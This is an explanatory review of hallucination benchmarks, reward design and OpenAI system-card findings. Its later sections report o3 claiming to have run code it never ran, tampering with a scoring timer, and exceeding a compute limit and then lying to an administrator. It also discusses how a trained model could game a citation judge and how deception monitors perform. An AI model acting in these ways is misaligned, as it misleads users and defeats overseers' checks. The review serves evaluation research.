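Chen and colleagues tested ten benchmarks after training, covering instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average rose slightly for Qwen3 8B, from 61.6 to 62.2, and fell slightly for Qwen3 4B, from 58.7 to 58.2. Scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed under any of the training methods, probably because the factual prompts had little to do with them. Most of the evidence that Binary RAR does less damage than VeriScore comes from AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, the two tests of open-ended writing and chat.

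The claim is weaker than it looks because the researchers stopped a run if any of the utility benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The reported scores therefore come from models selected partly for keeping those scores. The VeriScore model still lost more than 10% on AlpacaEval, perhaps because the benchmarks were checked only at intervals. In Binary RAR's favor, its runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, while the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 to avoid further damage. Still, the stopping rule could not detect losses in skills that the benchmarks didn't measure.

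An outside test found much smaller benefits. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. They scored the results with VeriScore's combined measure, which balances precision against the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
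| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The choice of measure can't fully explain the missing gain on Qwen3 8B. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the target is K supported claims, the combined score is 2S/(T + K) as long as S is no larger than K. Chen and colleagues' biographies went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6. With K at 20, that would raise the score from about 35% to 51%. In the rerun, the biography score only went from 39.9 to 40.05. This doesn't refute the original result, because Luo and colleagues had an interest in beating these baselines and may have tuned them less carefully. But it does suggest that the method depends on details such as the prompts, the stored pages and the strength of the KL penalty. The two rewards also produced final scores within a point of each other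 on all four models.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by the Peking University and Xiaomi group on the question of lost skills. It compared an all-or-nothing reward for supported answers with rewards that also gave credit for content. For each training question, other models wrote a checklist of the points a good answer should cover. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B. The first two columns cover questions about supplied documents, averaged over two judges. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from new material in its prompt, and the last column is a win rate in creative writing.

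| Reward | Fully supported | Checklist score | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail, relevance | 71% | 55% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 58% | 75% | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 15.9% | 37.6% |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but halved the win rate in creative writing, a task where support hardly matters. Adding detail and relevance terms adapted from Meta's reward brought both outside skills back to about their starting level. This supports Meta's approach, but with the same terms added, the CL-bench score of a second model, an 8-billion-parameter one derived from DeepSeek-R1, still fell from 6.4% to 2.5%. In both models, a mixture of support, checklist and relevance terms improved on the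 original model on every measure, but lost much of the gain in supported answers.

Unlike Binary RAR, the support-only reward fails answers for unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, so the loss may be smaller with Binary RAR. The loss still rules out the simplest explanation of Chen and colleagues' result, that a reward preserves other skills just because it is pass-or-fail.

None of the ten benchmarks required the model to call a tool. Binary RAR checks the text of an answer against pages that the experimenters collected, and the model never searches. The method, if applied unchanged to the toolmaker's agent, would give the same reward for a sales figure from the database and one recalled from pretraining, as long as neither contradicted the collected pages.

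Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, ran into this problem with a customer-support agent at T-Tech. Their reward compared each claim with the evidence the agent had retrieved for that answer. When they rewarded precision alone, a judge flagged 24.8% of the agent's text answers for hallucination, but only 61.8% of its responses addressed what the customer needed. When they also rewarded covering facts that human operators had mentioned and the agent's own sources could confirm, 68.3% of responses addressed the customer's need, but the judge flagged 32.5% of text answers.

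Early versions of the agent also tended to answer without consulting the relevant parts of the knowledge base. Stoianov and colleagues added a bonus for retrieval, which cut the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, though the agent answered fewer requests in text. Doubling the bonus raised the rate to 30.7%. Their final reward put more weight on precision and added penalties for errors that expert reviewers had found. The finished agent's hallucination rate was 8.6%, compared with 68.6% for the untrained model, but the share of responses that met the customer's need fell from 89.0% to 71.5%.

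## HalluHard: judging whether cited sources support an answer

Binary RAR passes any answer that the stored web pages don't contradict, and the model never has to name a source. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model must cite a source for each factual claim and a judge model then looks for the source and reads it. The best model tested had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search and 60% without.

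The toolmaker's agent could fail this test in two ways. It makes a reference error if the source it cites doesn't exist or the citation gets the source's details wrong, for example if it tells the board that sales were £18.3 million and cites a market survey that nobody published. It makes a content error if it cites the real annual report for that figure, but the report gives £17.6 million. Fan and colleagues give an example of a content error from their own field. A model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the paper that introduced it, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time.

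### Questions that search doesn't make easy

Older factual tests had become too easy for models with search. GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, and even without search the GPT-5 family gets only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact. Fan and colleagues therefore wrote or collected 950 opening questions that call for long answers about specialised material:

- 250 legal questions, most from an existing research set and 50 modelled on California bar exams;
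- 250 research questions based on paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000;
- 250 questions about medical guidelines;
- 200 programming requests in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

The papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so they were probably in the models' pretraining data. After each answer, a second language model, acting as the user, reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each conversation has three answers, and the answering model receives the full conversation so far.

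In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, they found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came back later. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 came back, so something else probably contributes, such as follow-up questions that ask for finer detail. In programming, rates fell over the conversation because users' requests tend to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

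### From an answer to a verdict

For law, research and medicine, the judging has four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from the answer, each with its citation. It skips hedges and admissions of ignorance.
2. A planning model writes a search query, receives five results and usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It can repeat this up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
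3. Software divides the retrieved text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning switched on, decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it supports the whole claim. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these fields and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each field.

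The HalluHard judge improves on earlier checkers mainly by reading full documents. SAFE, the checker that came with LongFact, reads only search-result snippets. In one case, a model cited a physics review for a claim about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets gave only a general description of the review. The HalluHard judge opened the review, found the discussion of this effect and accepted the claim, as the human graders had.

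Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages that don't exist, faulty installation commands and calls to functions that a package doesn't contain, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`. An answer with any one of these errors fails. The programming rate is therefore a share of answers, while the other three rates are shares of claims, and the published average mixes the two.

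### What search changed

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
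| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A true statement with the wrong source, or with the right source and a wrong page number, also counts toward the 84% rate, so the rate doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false.

Search lowered the hallucination rate in six of the eight comparisons. It raised Opus 4.5's rate in programming by 3.3 points and GPT-5.2's in law by 2.1, but both increases are small enough to be chance. When Fan and colleagues changed only how randomly another model, GLM-4.7, chose its words, its rate moved by as much as 4.8 points in law and 2.8 in programming. The results suggest that search helps much less in law than in research or medicine, but they don't support the idea that it generally makes models hallucinate more.

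Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The comparison also leaves out Gemini with search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned.

### Why content errors outlast reference errors

On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two error types overlap. The judge is instructed to fail the content of any claim whose source it can't confirm, so nearly every reference error also counts as a content error. Subtracting the reference error rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support.

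| Model, research questions | Source not confirmed | Real source, claim unsupported | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference errors for both models. It halved Opus 4.5's misreporting of real sources but left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. Even with search, the real sources GPT-5.2 cited failed to support its claims about half the time.

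Fan and colleagues suggest that this comes from what is easy to find online. A paper's title and authors appear on many web pages, so a single search result can confirm them. Its detailed findings often appear only in the full text, usually a PDF. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they could name the right paper and still have to guess what it reported.

The difference between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopedic pages, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarises its subject in plain statements, so a claim based on it is more likely to pass. Opus 4.5's lower rate is therefore weak evidence that it reads more carefully. A researcher who wanted the original study might prefer GPT-5.2's citations, but the score doesn't account for the quality of the source.

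Without search, a model has to produce the reference from what it learned in training. Fan and colleagues tested this separately with 350 short questions, some about works that don't exist and some about obscure real ones, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented works and to guess about obscure real ones, perhaps because partial knowledge makes a guess seem worth trying, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would suggest.

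### How often the judge is wrong

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students independently check more than 120 claims from ten research answers. This took around ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers first. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on. The second row shows a judge built on OpenAI's web search.

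| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI web search with students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard judge with students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The HalluHard judge did best on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI judge. But its three-point lead amounts to about four claims, and with a sample this small, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. For law, a single annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The annotator saw each decision before checking it, which may have raised the agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or programming.

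An error rate of 12% matters more as models improve. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether or not the claim is sound. If the true hallucination rate is h, the measured rate m is

$$m = h(1-e) + (1-h)\,e$$

With e at 0.121, a model that never hallucinated would still get a measured rate of 12%, and one with a true rate of 5% would get 16%. Opus 4.5's true rate of content errors on research questions would be about 95% without search and 23% with it, a larger improvement than the published one. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to fail a sound claim and to pass a bad one. The human checks report only overall agreement, so they can't confirm that assumption. But they show that HalluHard can reliably detect a drop from 84% to 30%, and that a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

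### Missing pages, paywalls and bundled claims

The judge must fail any citation it can't verify, so it tends to err by marking correct citations as hallucinations. In one legal answer, a model cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* with a volume and page number. The judge found the opinion online but couldn't confirm where it had appeared in print, so it counted the claim as a hallucination. The annotator found that the citation was correct. This was the judge's most common kind of mistake on legal references.

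The judge is also strict about details that most readers would overlook. The students accepted a citation to a 1992 physics article, but the judge failed it because the model gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher gives 637–645.

When a site blocks the judge, for example with a paywall, or returns an error, the judge's instructions are to record a technical problem, not a hallucination. The judge may therefore give opposite verdicts on two sources it can't read, if a search fails to find one and a website refuses access to the other. If a paywalled paper has a free abstract, the judge can confirm that the paper exists, but it may not infer anything the visible text doesn't state. It could therefore count a correct detail from the paper's results as a content error.

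Claim extraction worked well in the research sample. The extractor found 128 claims, only one of which it should have left out. It missed none that the students found, while the students overlooked several valid ones. The hallucination rate also depends on how much each claim contains. In law, an extracted item consists of one cited authority and everything the answer attributes to it, and every part needs support. Suppose the agent's email attributed four figures to the annual report and got one wrong. Counting them as one item would give a rate of 100%, and counting them as four would give 25%. HalluHard's rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from FActScore, which splits text into smaller facts.

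Bundling caused at least one false alarm. A model cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should treat struggle as part of learning, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge found that the book supports the idea but failed the claim because the sample questions weren't in it. The students thought the citation was fair. They also had some trouble deciding how closely a source must match a claim, since one wanted the source's exact terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words.

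### When judge and model make the same mistake

GPT-5-mini judges the answers, and it also wrote the research and medical questions. Several tested models, including GPT-5-mini itself, come from the same family. A judge that relied on its memory would probably accept many of the errors it shares with them. Making it find supporting text reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the judge still has to decide whether a passage supports a claim.

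In one case from the legal check, a court had ruled that the name "Fish-Fri" merely described a product. A model cited the ruling for a general rule about when puns in trademarks count as descriptive. The judge model accepted this, but the annotator objected that the court had never stated such a rule. The generalisation is plausible, and a judge model trained on similar text to the model that wrote it may be prone to the same mistake. Fan and colleagues don't break their human checks down by the model that wrote the answer, so we can't tell whether the judge accepts unsupported claims more often when they come from its own model family.

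Errors like this are hard for automatic checkers in general. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries chosen to be hard to judge and had people label the hallucinations. The best detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, where random guessing would get 50%. Those detectors are now old, and ordinary summaries are easier, but the result shows that a judge can have good average accuracy and still do very poorly on subtle cases.

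Showing a judge examples of such cases helps. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, reports that a judge called FaithJudge graded substantially better when it was shown hallucinations labelled by people before grading a new answer. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found.) However, someone has to label new examples whenever the kind of task changes.

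### Longer answers and missing ones

A hallucination rate also doesn't show how many unsupported claims a reader will encounter. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, while its hallucination rate hardly changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%. The longer answers gave a lawyer more citations to check and probably more bad ones.

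Some reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.2, but more reasoning didn't help consistently. Its hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Reasoning made no real difference for DeepSeek's models.

Sampling five claims per answer stops a model's longest answers from dominating its score. It only partly corrects for short answers looking more accurate because they say less, although Fan and colleagues argue that it addresses this problem. A model that made three safe claims and omitted everything difficult would still get a low hallucination rate, because the sample can only contain claims that the model wrote. Since the extractor skips admissions of ignorance, an answer that said only "I can't verify this" would contribute nothing to the rate. That is reasonable for a measure of hallucination, but a developer who chose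 models by this number alone could end up with one that rarely answers.

### FACTS Grounding: supplying the document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, avoids many of these problems by giving the model a document and asking it to answer only from that document. The judges have the same document, so nobody has to search for evidence, get past a paywall or check that the source exists. The benchmark then tests for intrinsic hallucination and for claims that the model adds from memory.

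FACTS Grounding also disqualifies answers that don't address the request, however accurate they are. If the manager asked for a summary of the annual report and the agent replied "The report covers 2025", the answer would fail even though the report supports it. HalluHard has no such rule. The original version of FACTS Grounding, from December 2024, averaged the verdicts of three judge models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which reduces the effect of any one judge favouring answers from its own model family.

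Disqualifying unhelpful answers works against evasive answers but much less against those that are short on content. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, it made little more than half as many correct claims on this benchmark's questions as before. A summary with four correct points can still address the request, so a rule against unhelpful answers would leave most of that loss unpenalized.

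Google has since included grounding in a wider set of factual tests. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, one of Google's own models led the new leaderboard. The article also lists some safeguards, including that Google keeps some of the questions private, documents its method and accepts models from other developers. Private questions make it harder to train on the answers, but they can't correct a judge that prefers a particular writing style.

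Models can also cite poorly even when they are given the document. CiteVQA, a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs and requires models to point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports each statement. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but only 59 when the citation also had to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest combined score, 76, and the strongest open model got 22.5.

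Unlike most errors in HalluHard, these occur when the answer is right and the evidence was available. A test that only compares the answer with the document would miss them. But for the toolmaker's board, a correct sales figure that cites the wrong table in a 40-page report is nearly as hard to check as one with no source. A model can also answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to fit, so the result weakens Fan and colleagues' assumption in HalluHard that a citation that checks out is evidence that the model drew on that source.

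### When the judge's verdict becomes a reward

An evaluator can tolerate a judge that is wrong 12% of the time by ignoring small differences in scores. These errors matter more in training, because each verdict changes the model. Suppose GRPO samples eight equally sound answers and the judge wrongly fails two of them. The six that pass get an advantage of +0.58 and the two that fail get −1.73, so the model learns to avoid two good answers.

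If such errors are random, they mostly cancel out over many prompts. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a perfect judge gives a sound claim one point more than an unsound one. A judge that errs 12% of the time in either direction gives it 0.76 points more on average, so training still favors sound claims, though it is slower and noisier.

All-or-nothing rewards make even a judge's random errors harmful. If the judge wrongly rejects 12% of sound claims and the reward requires every claim to pass, a perfect answer with two claims passes 77% of the time, and a perfect answer with ten claims passes only 28% of the time. The model would learn to write less even if it never made a mistake. Binary RAR's lenient verifier should wrongly reject fewer sound claims.

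Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn to exploit them, as Wei and colleagues' model apparently did when strict matching rules led it to decline almost every question. HalluHard is a test, not a reward, but a model trained on its verdicts could raise its score by citing sites that block the judge, since those citations never count as hallucinations. It could also avoid obscure sources, even when they are the best ones, because the judge is more likely to miss them. Or it could copy a source's exact wording because the judge is less likely to accept a paraphrase, which is the only one of these strategies that would make the model's claims better supported.

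A high rate of agreement with people before training doesn't rule this out. The students in the HalluHard check graded answers from models that had never trained against that judge. A model that trains against the judge will write more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge's error rate on that model's answers can rise while the model's score improves. To notice this, developers need people to check the trained model's answers, as Tian and colleagues did with their biographies, or at least a second judge that the model never trained against.

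## Fabricated work in deployed models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the training experiments so far used small open models, and their designers published the rewards. Companies that sell large models seldom describe their training in that detail, but they publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's system cards from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) include tests for both false facts and false accounts of work. OpenAI ran most of these tests itself, often on private data.

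### o3 answered more questions and made more errors

o3 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can search the web and run Python code as it reasons. One of the factual tests in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* is PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives results per 100 questions for o3, the smaller o4-mini, and o1, an earlier reasoning model. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI's figures for right and wrong answers are shares of all questions, as they are for SimpleQA.

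| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25% |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57% |

o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, and adds that the cause needs more research. The figures fit that account. o3 attempted about 29 more questions per 100 than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o3, but o1 scores higher if each error costs more than about 0.7 points.

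Outsiders can't take the analysis much further. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI and that the company seemed to have shared no other details of it. OpenAI then left PersonQA out of the hallucination section of its GPT-5 card, so readers can't tell from the two cards whether GPT-5 corrected this weakness.

### Code that never ran

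Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that o3 also claimed to have done work it hadn't done. The prerelease version it tested had no tool for running code but often told users that it had run some. For example, when asked for a large prime number, it claimed to have generated and checked one with a Python program. When users questioned such claims, o3 tended to defend them with more false claims, such as that it had run the code on a laptop.

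Transluce suggested several causes for o3's fabrications. Some apply to any language model, such as the tendency to hallucinate and to agree with users. Others concern how OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model gains nothing by admitting that it can't do something. Pretending to run code may also have helped o3 work through some training problems. OpenAI's software also discarded the chain of thought after each answer, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model had no record of its reasoning and may have made up a plausible account. Transluce couldn't test these hypotheses without access to OpenAI's training.

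OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. It also states that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward. This statement is consistent with the hypothesis about rewards, but it isn't the result of an experiment on o3.

The o3 card includes two related findings by outside testers. In one, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, asked o3 to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring code, for instance by changing the timing functions so that they recorded a very short runtime. A checker that only looked for results that no tool had returned would miss this, because a tool did return the false number.

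Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 and o4-mini a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. In one test, the agent had a limit of 100 computing credits and was told not to change it. The agent raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within 100 and gave a false explanation for its success. Because Apollo nudged the models, the test shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

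### GPT-5's factual errors

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which succeeded o3. OpenAI trained the models to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when they rely on their own knowledge, which matters because many developers use them without a browsing tool. The GPT-5 system card describes neither the factual reward nor the training algorithm, so readers can't tell from the results which part of the training worked.

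OpenAI first tested the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. A grader model with web access checked the responses for major and minor errors. The figures come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's card.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
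| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

By these rates, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3, and only half a correct claim fewer. The trade was worse for gpt-5-main, which made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, the fast model it replaced, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. The headline figure, a 26% lower hallucination rate, doesn't show this loss, though some of the missing claims may have been padding.

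People who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, when they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But if the people were right in only a third of the disputed cases, the grader was wrong about 8% of the claims they checked, which is more than the error rate it measured for gpt-5-thinking. The large gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is probably real, since the same grader marked both, but the exact rates are uncertain.

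A second test used public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. This time o3 graded each answer by checking its claims on the web, in batches of ten. The table shows the percentage of wrong claims, from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
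| o3, browsing | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3, no browsing | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

gpt-5-thinking had less than a fifth of o3's error rate in every comparison, and did better without browsing than o3 did with it. o3 was grading its own answers as well as its successor's, which should have favoured o3 if it had any effect.

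However, o3 was a weak baseline. Without browsing, it got 24.2% of its claims in biographies wrong, while the older GPT-4o got 5.6% wrong. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was about a third lower than GPT-4o's in biographies and slightly higher on LongFact. GPT-4o may have written fewer or safer claims, which these rates would not show. On these prompts, at least, much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 seems to have come from fixing a problem that OpenAI's reasoning models had introduced. The improvement was smaller on the short questions in SimpleQA, where the error rate fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking.

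### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

To reduce false accounts of work, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The training covered three situations in which earlier models had often been deceptive:

- coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent can't remove, such as missing network access or a job too large to finish;
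- questions that require a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes;
- requests that lack something essential, such as a question about an image that isn't there.

This design avoids much of the difficulty of checking facts. The trainers broke the task themselves, so they know that the agent never received the missing information. If they disabled the toolmaker's sales database and an agent claimed to have looked up a sales figure there, they would know it was lying without knowing the true figure.

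The card compares gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four tests. For the first three, the table gives the share of answers that OpenAI classified as deceptive, so lower is better. The fourth, AbstentionBench, comes from outside researchers and contains questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. For this test, the table gives the share of those questions on which the model abstained, so higher is better.

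| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The model improved greatly on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, where it still failed to abstain on nearly half the questions. This suggests that it learned to report familiar kinds of obstacles better than it learned to notice that a question has no answer.

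Alongside these figures, OpenAI does not report how often a model makes the opposite mistake of declaring a task impossible when it could have done it. Rewarding a model for admitting failure could encourage this mistake too, unless training also includes enough tasks that the model can complete. If the database is always broken in a test, an agent that reports a database failure whenever a query looks difficult would score very well.

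OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of real use. A monitor read the models' chains of thought and flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags depends on how common deception is in the data, so it may be lower in real use.

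The flagged rate fell by 56%, compared with 82% on the test with broken browsing tools. The only type of deception that became more common was omitting citations that the instructions required, although in many of these cases gpt-5-thinking had no relevant source to cite.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method that trains a model to report on its own answer. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user, and a system message then asks it for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

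Suppose the toolmaker's agent never sent the email but told the manager that it had. An honest confession would list "email the figure to the board" and mark it as not done. The admission would raise the reward for the confession and leave the reward for the answer unchanged.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't reliably count the words, so it wrote a number after each sentence to make it look as if it had counted them. It labelled the first sentence "12", but that sentence has 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

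In one experiment, OpenAI graded both the model's answers and its confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which appeared more accurate while becoming less so. But its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one that will satisfy a grader.

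Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations left unconfessed would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Training a model to confess doesn't remove its incentive to fabricate. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line. A model can earn a reward for confessing to bad behaviour and still keep the reward for the behaviour itself. So if a grader accepts a made-up sales figure, the agent gets the highest total reward by making up the figure and then confessing. If OpenAI reduced the answer's reward for whatever the model confessed, the model would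 have an incentive to hide it.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The method is therefore less useful against ordinary factual errors, since an agent that misremembers the sales figure and believes the wrong number doesn't know it has made an error to confess. The method should work better on false reports of work, because the agent's own record shows whether it sent the email. Even then, the manager benefits only if someone requests the confession and acts on it. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and tested it with relatively little data and computing power.

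### The same model with different scores

Comparing the figures in one system card with those in the next can give a misleading measure of progress, as the table shows. Each row gives two results that OpenAI published at different times for a model of the same name.

| Model and measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| o3, wrong answers on SimpleQA | 51% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking, wrong claims in ChatGPT-style conversations | 4.5% | 1.1% |
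| gpt-5-thinking, answers with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

OpenAI updates its models after release and uses the latest version in comparisons, which may explain the change for o3. The later GPT-5 figures come from a secondary source, AIgazine's account of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. One GPT-5 measure fell and the other rose, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error.

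On that newer test, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, a 27% reduction from GPT-5. The 4.5% in the original GPT-5 card came from a different test, so comparing against it would overstate the reduction as 82%. Newer versions were not always more accurate. GPT-5.1 Thinking had higher rates than GPT-5 of both wrong claims (1.5%) and answers with a major error (8.8%). An update to GPT-5 between August and October 2025 also raised its SimpleQA error rate from 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

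The 0.8% rate also depends heavily on the kind of question. The same model had a rate of 38% on HalluHard's specialist questions, even with web search. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to everyday use, while HalluHard's is more relevant to a lawyer or researcher.

GPT-5.5 Instant reportedly made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This figure can't be combined with the GPT-5.2 results to show a trend, because the prompts and the baseline are both different.

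For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. The deception it looked for included using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, which earlier research had found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI uses the resulting estimates mainly to detect large deteriorations before release, and warns that they can't perfectly reproduce real use.

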